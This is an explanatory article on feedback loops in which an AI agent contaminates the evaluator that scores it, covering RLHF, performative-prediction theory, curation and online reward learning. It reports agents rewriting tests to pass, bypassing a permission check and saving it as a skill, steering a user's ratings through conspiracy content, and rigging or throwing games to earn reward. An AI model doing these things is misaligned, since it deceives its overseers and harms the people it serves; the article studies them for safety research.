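# Feedback loops in which an AI agent's behaviour contaminates the evaluator that scores it

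## What the feedback loop is and what it consists of

Developers train many AI systems by having an evaluator score their answers or actions, then adjusting the system to earn higher scores. A feedback loop arises when the system's behaviour also changes the evaluator or the data it relies on. An error in the scoring can then shape the system's behaviour, and the changed behaviour can feed back to the evaluator as apparent evidence that the scoring was right.

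### The parts of the loop

The *agent* is the AI system being scored, such as a chatbot or a program that writes code. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its output. In a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text, that rule is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the score, such as a suite of software tests, a human rater, a customer pressing a thumbs-up button, or another model.

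Evaluators rarely measure what the developer cares about. A company with a support chatbot wants its customers' problems solved, but it can easily collect only a satisfaction rating. The rating is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real one. *Ground truth* is the real quality, measured by a check that the agent cannot influence, such as a network log showing whether the customer's router came back online.

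Sometimes the evaluator is itself a model. An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade outputs. A *reward model* learns from comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give every answer a number *r* such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. This is called the Bradley–Terry model.

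Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train the agent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. The optimisation normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Some restraint is needed because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

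### Once round the loop

Suppose a telephone company's chatbot answers in about 60 words half of the time and in about 300 words the other half. Both versions solve the customer's problem equally often, but the reward model mistakenly scores the long one 0.2 points higher. By the formula above, it predicts that raters will prefer the long answer 55% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%. A routine accuracy check could easily miss this error.

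Training magnifies the flaw. The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of one answer over another by *e* to the power of their reward difference divided by β. With β at 0.1, a 0.2-point lead for long answers multiplies their odds by *e*², about 7.4, which raises their share from 50% to 88%. Real training only approximates this policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces how a shift in raters' judgements passes through the reward model into the policy, notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity and the optimisation procedure.

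The company now collects new preferences by sampling two answers to each question from the current chatbot. At the start, half of these pairs contained one short answer and one long one, but now only 21% do. If the refitted reward model keeps its 0.2-point flaw and training continues from the current chatbot, the next round raises the share of long answers to 98%, and only one pair in 28 contains both a short and a long answer.

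Those few pairs provide nearly all the direct evidence about the value of length. Raters with no preference for length would choose the longer answer in half of them, and a large enough dataset would then correct the flaw. But real raters often favour longer answers, as the reward model does. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, that people find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Once the short answers are gone, raters also can't see that sixty words would have been enough.

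Never refitting the reward model would break this loop, but its scores would become less reliable. The reward model learned from the original chatbot's answers, and training moves the chatbot towards answers unlike those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that periodically retraining the reward model, with the old comparisons reweighted towards the agent's current behaviour, significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Many developers also want new comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a preference dataset collected in advance, from online RLHF, which gathers more preferences during training. The telephone company uses online RLHF, which allows the error to pass through the loop again.

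### Four routes into the evaluator

*Evaluator contamination* is a change that an agent causes in the evaluator that scores it, or in the data that evaluator observes. It happens in four ways, and one product can combine several of them.

The telephone company's chatbot contaminates its reward model through the training data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) measured each step of this route in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that on prompts containing the phrase "can you" it tended to produce either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between versions with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not biased towards the keyword. But in 41.21% of the resulting preference pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword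 and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. A reward model trained on those pairs gave the "AI" version the higher score in 76.9% of new matched pairs. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

Nobody in the chain preferred the keyword itself, but the preference labels recorded which answer was better and not why, so the keyword was reinforced along with quality. When Hahm and colleagues removed the correlation between the two, the amplification did not occur. They had created that correlation on purpose, so the result shows that the keyword can be amplified through the whole chain, but not how often ordinary models start out with such a correlation.

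An agent can contaminate an evaluator whose weights never change if the evaluator reads material that the agent writes. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits files under one of three evaluators. The first relies on the agent's own report, and since the agent described every change as an improvement, this evaluator in effect accepted everything. The second is a separate, stronger model that reads the agent's summary of the change, the files themselves and its own past verdicts. The third uses an outside measurement. The stronger model has more information than the first evaluator, but almost all of it comes from the agent or from the model's own earlier verdicts on the agent's work. Coding agents can influence their evaluators more crudely, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with an agent that rewrites a software test so that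 it always passes.

When people score an agent, the agent can change those people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a system can either expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would initially rate the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Over any span longer than two steps, a system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time will always choose exposure. This influence is hard to audit because Bob's later ratings are sincere, and he will say they are accurate if an auditor asks.

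Some developers use one model as both agent and evaluator, so every training update that alters the agent also alters the evaluator. Such an evaluator also tends to favour its own output from the start. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared human and machine feedback in education and found that language models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and feedback from teaching assistants lower. Using a different model as the judge does not necessarily help, because related models share training data and stylistic conventions, and research cited in the paper suggests that a judge favours text resembling its own, whoever wrote it.

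### Related problems that are not this loop

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for, and it can happen without any change in the evaluator. Suppose the telephone company freezes its reward model, and the chatbot learns that headings and bullet points earn extra points. It fills its answers with both, though any given answer would score the same in December as in January. Wang and colleagues describe how the score usually keeps rising while real quality levels off and eventually falls, with a wider gap under stronger optimisation. They use the term broadly, and count mutual adaptation between evaluator and agent among its causes. A narrower use that excludes changes in the evaluator is helpful because the two problems need different repairs. Replacing a frozen evaluator with an independent one removes the error from the scoring, whereas a contaminated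 evaluator's error may pass to its successor through the data. The two problems also occur in sequence, because hacked outputs can easily end up as contaminated training data.

Engineers more often use "contamination" to mean that benchmark answers have leaked into training data. That contamination runs in the opposite direction, from the test to the agent. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks. The models had seen some of the answers, but the tests themselves had not changed.

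*Evaluation drift* is any change over time in the score that the same output would receive, whether or not the agent caused it. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive versions of commercial language models review the same conference submissions. The share of papers rated on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Opus (183 papers), and by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini (60 papers). Newer versions are not always harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored a fixed set of research proposals with adjacent versions of open models and found that Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it almost useless for ranking them, though its written comments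 remained specific to each proposal.

A developer can detect drift in the evaluator by rescoring a fixed set of old outputs. To tell whether the agent caused the drift, the developer also needs to compare the evaluator with one that was never exposed to the agent's outputs.

### Where the error stays after a correction

Suppose a supervisor at the telephone company finds a 300-word reply to a question about opening hours and replaces it with one line. The customer who asked is better served. The preference for length survives in up to four other places:

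- the agent's weights, which make long answers likely for every other question;
- the evaluator's data, where the old comparisons remain until someone removes or relabels them;
- the evaluator's weights, which go on awarding the extra 0.2 points;
- any shared memory, such as a file of past successes that the chatbot consults and an LLM judge reads as examples.

After one of these is cleaned, the others can contaminate it again. If the company resets the chatbot to its original weights and trains it against the same reward model, the answers lengthen again. If it resets the reward model and refits it to the old comparisons, the extra points can come back. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and earns a high task score with it. A later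 model trained on that agent's work may inherit the shortcut, and deleting the original entry does not remove the copies.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how durable a stored error can be. They tested Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Tasks in a poisoned benchmark led the system to add a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Because the poison came from the benchmark rather than the agent's own behaviour, the experiment is evidence about how errors persist, not how a loop begins. Errors also persist in commercial products.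 OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a misplaced reward, and the habit reappeared in a model whose training had begun before the company found the cause.

### Stable points and collapse

One round of the loop takes the present state *s* (the agent, the evaluator and their data) to a new state *F*(*s*). A *stable point* is a state *s*\* that further rounds leave unchanged:

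$$F(s^*) = s^*$$

That equation doesn't include ground truth, so a loop can be stable while its scores are wrong. The telephone company's loop could settle with nearly every answer at 300 words. Raters would see almost nothing else, the refitted reward model would reproduce its earlier scores, and training would stop changing the agent. A dashboard would look the same if the training had succeeded. Wang and colleagues say that agents and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots, which would be stable points of this kind.

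Pagan (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, concluded from examples and a simulated recommender system that feedback loops in automated decision-making can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. In the simplest mathematical models, whether repeated rounds settle depends on how strongly each round's data respond to the latest change.

*Collapse* occurs when ground-truth quality falls, or outputs become more uniform, while the score holds steady or rises. The chatbot has collapsed if it sends every customer the same friendly template and its satisfaction rating stays high even though fewer routers come back online. A collapsed loop can also be stable, in which case waiting for more rounds will not help.

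Evidence about these loops comes from mathematical proofs, controlled experiments (often on small models, with an error the researchers planted), companies' reports on faults in their own products, and audits that rescore fixed outputs. The company reports come closest to ordinary use but are the hardest for outsiders to check.

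## Mathematical results on retraining with data that the model has shaped

The mathematics for determining whether the telephone company's loop settles or diverges comes from the study of *performative* predictions, which change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### The distribution map and repeated retraining

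*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a model by its parameters θ, such as a neural network's weights. Its main device is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys the model. In the telephone company's case, θ stands for the weights of the reward model, and D(θ) for the comparisons the company collects after training its chatbot against that reward model. The chatbot has no symbol of its own because D includes everything it does in response to the reward model.

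*Repeated risk minimisation* is the formal name for retraining on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here *z* is one data point, and the loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model θ fits it. The next model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the present model brought about. Whether this process settles depends on three quantities:

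- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other as if both were piles of soil.
- γ, the *strong convexity* of the loss, measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means a narrow bowl with one clear bottom.
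- β, the *smoothness*, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. (It has nothing to do with the RLHF penalty, which shares the letter.)

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. To see why, suppose the parameters move by a distance *d*. The data then move by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. For a loss with curvature γ, that change shifts the minimum by at most βε*d*/γ. This is less than *d* when ε is below γ/β, so each round moves the model less than the round before.

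### A one-dimensional example

Let θ be an evaluator's estimate of a single quantity, such as how many points an extra paragraph is worth. Raters who have never dealt with the agent would put the value at 1. The agent adapts to the evaluator, however, and its behaviour raises the average label in the next batch to 1 + εθ. With the loss ½(*z* − θ)², the best fit is the average of the data, so

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta$$

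For this loss, γ and β both equal 1, so the convergence condition becomes ε < 1. The last column below covers the case where anchor data with an average of 1 replaces half of the data.

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = 1.2, half anchor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 | 2.18 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2.5 |

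When ε is 0.5, the estimate tends to 1/(1 − ε) = 2, twice the value without feedback. The evaluator looks accurate at this value because the data it receives also average 2. When ε is 1.2, the estimate grows without limit.

If an auditor notices that the settled estimate of 2 is too high and resets it to 1, the next refits give 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the estimate returns to 2. This happens because the reset did not change how the agent responds to the evaluator.

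Anchor data change the loop itself. If they make up a share *a* of each batch, the average label is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 + εθ), which simplifies to

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = 1 + (1-a)\,\varepsilon\theta$$

It takes far less anchor data to keep the loop from diverging than to remove the bias. With ε at 1.2, the factor (1 − *a*)ε drops below 1 once *a* exceeds 1/6, so 20% anchor data is enough to make the loop converge, but it converges to 25. At 50% the limit is 2.5, and bringing it within 10% of the right value takes about 92% anchor data.

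### Why a stable point need not be optimal

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it brought about, but another model might have an even lower loss on the data that *it* would bring about. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it would itself bring about.

They illustrate the gap with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.6 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.125, where the forecast and the true chance are both 62.5% and the average squared error is 0.2344. A forecast of 66.7% gives the lowest possible error, 0.2333. The coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but the error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

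In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish *learning*, which fits a model to present conditions, from *steering*, which shifts the data to make them easier to predict. Retraining involves only learning, but an agent that optimises over many rounds can also gain by steering its evaluator. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

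A developer can check stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality has no such test, because a developer can't tell from one model's deployment how other models would perform on the data that their own deployments would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* bounds how fast the loss changes with the data.

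That bound gives little reassurance about a contaminated evaluator, because performative optimality, like stability, does not take ground truth into account. In the one-dimensional example with ε at 0.5 and the spread of the labels constant, the stable point and the performative optimum are both exactly 2. The evaluator then predicts its own data as well as possible but is still wrong by a factor of two.

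### Where LLM training departs from the theorem

A reward model built on a neural network does not have a convex loss, so its loss cannot be strongly convex. A linear reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry log loss does have a convex loss, but it is not strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues construct a smooth, convex loss under which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 for ever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

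The second difficulty is that sensitivity depends partly on the RLHF penalty. If the telephone company cut its penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, a lead of 0.02 points would lengthen the chatbot's answers as much as the 0.2-point lead did. A developer who loosens the penalty to get more out of training therefore makes the next batch of data more sensitive to small errors in the reward model. Nobody can determine ε from a training pipeline in advance, so finding out how a refitted reward model behaves requires experiments on iterated RLHF.

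Both surveys stress that the distribution map also requires the same deployed model to produce the same data every time, whatever came before. A chatbot that continues training from its current weights violates this condition. If the company restores January's reward model in June, the June chatbot will still give June's answers. The reset in the one-dimensional example was therefore optimistic, because it assumed that the agent adjusts at once to an estimate of 1, which gives a next value of 1.5. If the agent still behaves as it did under an estimate of 2, the labels average 2 and the first refit undoes the whole correction.

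Finally, the theorem assumes that each refit uses the full distribution. Perdomo and colleagues also give a finite-sample version, but the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so it is useless as a guide for text.

### Convergence without smooth responses

A small change in an evaluator can sometimes cause a sudden change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which every label is 0 if the estimate is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. When the evaluator is repeatedly retrained on the latest batch, its estimate alternates between 0 and 1, and no estimate is stable. Something similar could happen if an agent always picks the answer with the higher reward, since a tiny change in the rewards could flip its choice.

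Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a result that needs no assumption about how the data respond to the model. It applies to *no-regret* learning algorithms, whose average loss over a long run comes to match or beat that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Such an algorithm produces *T* models over *T* rounds, and one of them is then picked at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable in the sense that no single replacement would do noticeably better on the data the mixture brings about. A replacement's advantage is at most the total regret divided by *T*, which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

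In the alternating case, retraining on all past data instead of the latest batch makes the estimates converge. Starting from an estimate of 1, the successive averages are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, and they approach 1/2 because the old data limit how far each new batch can move the estimate. Allowing mixtures also avoids a computational barrier. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once ε exceeds γ/β, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

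Their result extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, so it also covers a chatbot that carries its weights forward. The other conditions are harder to meet. The standard no-regret algorithms need convex losses and a bounded range of parameters. The result also requires drawing a model at random from all earlier ones, whereas developers deploy their newest.

This kind of stability is also weak. If the diverging example with ε at 1.2 allows only estimates between 0 and 10, the estimate climbs to 10 and stays there, because the labels then average 13 and 10 is the closest permitted value. The evaluator is therefore stable at the worst setting available. Farina and Perdomo note that in some worst cases the stable solutions have the highest loss of all.

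### Which signals survive retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks where a loop with strong feedback ends up if something restrains it. He splits the data into a *stable signal* *s*, which does not depend on the model, and a part that follows the model's own predictions. If the developer adds a penalty δ on large estimates, the example becomes

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \frac{s + \varepsilon\theta}{1+\delta}$$

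This converges whenever the size of ε is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty δ ensures convergence for any amount of positive feedback. The limit is *s*/(1 + δ − ε). With *s* at 1 and ε at 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 gives 3.33 and a penalty of 1 gives 1.25. The size of the estimate therefore depends on a penalty that the developer chose for other reasons.

The ranking is still correct if the feedback is equally strong for all the answers the evaluator scores, because every score then ends up as the same multiple of its stable signal. Hardt gives the example of a platform where 90% of a click comes from how prominently an item is displayed and 10% from its quality. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking the items by quality.

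If the telephone company's raters have no preference about length, length has no stable signal, and with ε at 0.5 retraining shrinks a mistaken length bonus of 0.2 points to 0.1 and then 0.05. The stable signal is independent of the model, but it is not necessarily correct. If raters favour long answers whatever the chatbot does, that preference is part of the stable signal and retraining preserves it.

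Equal feedback is also a strong assumption. Hardt's analysis allows the strength to vary, so each answer has its own *s* and ε and its limit is *s*/(1 + δ − ε). If one answer has a stable signal of 1 and feedback of 0.2, and another has a stable signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.9, then without a penalty (δ = 0) they end up at 1.25 and 3, and the answer with the weaker stable signal wrongly ranks higher. An LLM can add paragraphs or compliments far more easily than it can become more accurate, so unequal feedback seems likely.

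One of Hardt's results could help with repair. If the feedback is constant, its strength, ε, can be calculated from three successive estimates. In the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, the second step is half the size of the first, so ε is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 1 from the second estimate leaves 1, the value without feedback. The same calculation works for the diverging sequence 1, 2.2, 3.64, where ε is 1.2 and 2.2 − 1.2 × 1 is again 1. It fails if the value without feedback or the feedback itself changes between rounds, as the feedback would while an agent is discovering new ways to raise its score. Sampling noise would also make the ratio of the steps less accurate once they become small.

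Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models retrained on a mixture of fresh text and their own output. If fresh text makes up 10% of every training set, each round shrinks the gap between the model and the fresh text's distribution by 10%, so closing nine-tenths of the gap takes about 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old synthetic text and only adds to the pool, closing nine-tenths of the gap takes more than ten billion rounds, assuming each addition is also 10% fresh text and the starting pool is as large as one addition.

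Fresh text removes the bias completely here, but anchor data did not in the one-dimensional example. Here the rest of the training data is the language model's own unfiltered output, which repeats its current distribution. That output keeps the model where it is, so any fresh text moves it towards the truth. In the one-dimensional example, the agent's behaviour pushed the labels beyond what the anchor data would support. Selecting among a model's outputs has a similar effect.

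### Retraining on outputs that a verifier accepts

Developers often generate many outputs, discard those that a *verifier* rejects and train on the rest. The verifier may be a person, a stronger model or a program. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this for linear regression, where a model estimates the true coefficients. Their verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, which they call its *knowledge center*, and accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to what that center predicts. Although the verifier only accepts or rejects points, its decisions gradually move the model's estimates toward the knowledge center.

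Filtering can help considerably in the first round. An estimate from a small real dataset is noisy, and filtering removes synthetic points that reflect the noise. The model improves if the reduction in noise outweighs the error the verifier introduces. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to the verifier's center, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

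A small calculation shows how the early gain can reverse. Suppose the starting estimate is right on average but has a mean squared error of 1, the verifier's center is 0.5 away from the truth, and each round halves the estimate's distance to that center. With unlimited synthetic data, the error goes from 1 to 0.31, then 0.20, then 0.21, and rises towards 0.25. The model is best after the second round, and each later round makes it slightly worse. If the center is 1.5 away, the error falls to 0.81 after one round, then rises to 1.33 after the second and approaches 2.25. The error falls in the first round in both cases, so a developer who judged the method by that round would approve it.

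Yi and colleagues confirmed the convergence to a biased center in a 60-round simulation, then tried larger models. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its output, as judged by a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000. Without filtering, quality deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined.

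For text, they had SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarise news articles, and kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with a reference summary. Results improved over the early rounds and then levelled off. This verifier had a correct answer to compare against, so the experiment supports the claim about early gains but hardly tests how a biased verifier affects a language model.

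The theory also assumes that the true coefficients always lie within the range the verifier accepts as plausible, and that the verifier never changes. Either assumption may fail for an LLM judge. If a developer refits the judge on the outputs it accepted, its center moves too, and the proof no longer establishes where the model will end up. Yi and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that natural language may have no single true model to converge to.

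### Curation by people when models learn from each other

People also act as verifiers when they choose which outputs to share, which is usually called *curation*. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) starts from a 2024 result by Ferbach and colleagues about a single model retrained on outputs selected by people with fixed preferences. Such a model moves towards the outputs with the highest expected reward, so more curation always brings it closer to what the curators want. Yi and colleagues note that this also makes diversity collapse.

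Zhang and colleagues study two models that train on each other's outputs. Their convergence theorem uses the same quantities as Perdomo and colleagues' result, but with a separate sensitivity, curvature and smoothness limit for each model. Enough real data in both training sets guarantees a unique stable point. At that point, however, extra curation of one model can leave it further from the curators' preferences.

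In an invented example, people curate a text model's captions for usefulness alone. They choose correctly each time, and the captions they pick are on average one unit more useful than the rest, but also three units less detailed. An image model learns from these captions and draws vaguer pictures. The text model then learns from captions of those pictures and loses half a unit of usefulness for every unit of detail lost. Curation adds 1 unit of usefulness and the exchange between the models removes 1.5, so the system settles half a unit below where it would have been without curation.

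Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of a text model and an image model with the same net effect of −0.5. The example is less convincing than it looks, because retraining would never reach the stable point they calculate. The interaction they chose multiplies deviations in one direction by about −1.64 on every full exchange between the models, so the system swings further from that point each time.

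Their simulation with 24-dimensional models is better evidence. When the models influenced each other weakly, extra curation of the first model also improved the second. When the influence was strong, it still improved the first model but made the second worse, so a team that measured only the first model would have missed the harm.

The proofs again require strongly convex losses, although Zhang and colleagues report that curation also failed to help consistently in experiments with image generators and a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The requirement for real data may be harder to satisfy, because it applies to both models, which can belong to different companies, and a developer who collects training text from the web cannot tell exactly how much of it another model wrote.

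### Preferences that follow the outputs

All these results are for curators whose tastes stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, the model generates several outputs, a user picks one, with more appealing outputs more likely to be picked, and the model is retrained on the picks. The user's preferences then shift part of the way towards the retrained model's average output.

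If the model trains only on these picks, any single output can become a stable point, where the model produces only that output and users prefer it to all others. Wei and colleagues prove that an output will take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's distribution and users' preferences, regardless of its quality.

An example with two styles of answer shows this. Suppose the model produces style A 60% of the time and style B the rest, and users' liking for each style equals its current share. Users choose between two answers at a time, and under the Bradley–Terry formula they pick A over B 55% of the time. The share of A rises to 62.4% after one round of retraining and 65.3% after two, and it continues towards 100%. Had A started at 40%, it would have disappeared. This resembles the case of Bob the conspiracy theorist, except that here ordinary retraining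 on sincere choices produces the lock-in, without any attempt to change the user.

*Reference data* comes from a fixed source and plays the role of anchor data. Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of it in the training data, the loop has one stable point and reaches it from any start. In the two-style case, retraining on picks alone multiplies a small departure from an even split by 1.25. If more than 20% of the training data is reference data split evenly between the styles, that factor falls below 1 and the lock-in disappears.

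The general guarantee requires much more reference data. It rests on a limit to how far one round of curation can magnify a difference between two models, and for users as selective as those in the two-style case, that limit is about 139. The proof works only if picks make up less than 1/139 of the training data, so over 99% must be reference data. The true requirement can evidently be far lower, so the theorem establishes that reference data can prevent lock-in, but not how much a developer needs.

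The weakest assumption for a deployed chatbot is the rule for how users' preferences change. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which people's opinions shifted towards those of a biased writing assistant, which supports the direction of the effect. But they assume that users drift towards the chatbot's average output and never tire of it. Users who grew bored with a common style would move away from it, and people who also read, talk and work elsewhere have other influences on their taste that the chatbot does not control.

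## Theory of agents that can influence how they are scored

In the retraining models of the previous section, each round fits the latest data without accounting for its own effect on the next batch. An agent that plans further ahead could take that effect into account and choose actions that change how its evaluator learns. Some theorists consider this foresight a danger, while others attribute failure to the lack of it.

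### Learning a reward function while maximising it

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that must learn its reward function while already collecting reward. Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to succeed in.

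Formally, the agent's actions and observations make up a history *h*. A *learning process* ρ gives the probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ) of each reward function *R* after each complete history. The agent does not know which environment μ it is in, and it starts with a prior ξ over the possible ones. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, satisfies

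$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

In words, the environment settles what the right reward function is, and the agent's history only provides evidence about the environment.

*Unriggable* is a weaker property. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions that remain possible after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point *h*′ in the history onwards, the expected value

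$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h', \pi, \xi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π. The agent may then affect which reward function it gets in a particular case, but it cannot shift the average.

The child's situation can have either property or neither, depending on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Average reward function after asking the mother | Average after asking the father | Property |
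|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, with even odds on which | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each with even odds | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | banker | doctor | riggable |

The middle case is influenceable because the parents may disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so η would have to assign both careers a probability of 1 in that environment, which is impossible. In the last case, the child picks a career by picking a parent. The telephone company's loop would be riggable in the same way if the chatbot chose which customers received the satisfaction survey.

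An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But if it makes the change, it earns the reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

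Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined on a larger set of environments, that gives the same predictions about observations and the same average reward function after every complete history. This requires a rich enough set of environments, and the set of all deterministic environments is always sufficient.

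A process that is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one can still lead to bad behaviour. Two processes with the same averages have the same optimal behaviour, so the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess process also leads the agent to throw the game. In the example of the child with independent answers, the counterpart needs a reward function that neither parent would recommend. In the environment where both parents would say "banker", it is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from choosing its reward function, but somebody still has to make sure that the environment determines the right one.

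A worse defect of riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to choose a guaranteed loss. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent 1 point whichever career is right. The agent still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point for asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by either standard, with 10 points instead of 9 if "banker" is right and 1 instead of 0 if "doctor" is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions produces such a loss.

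They also trained agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, a parent on either side and a penalty of 0.1 per step. When the agent could already predict that the mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her, because only an actual answer could change its reward function. It scored 9.5 points instead of 9.9 as a result. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. This scored 4.9 points under its existing even mixture of the two reward functions, but −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking.

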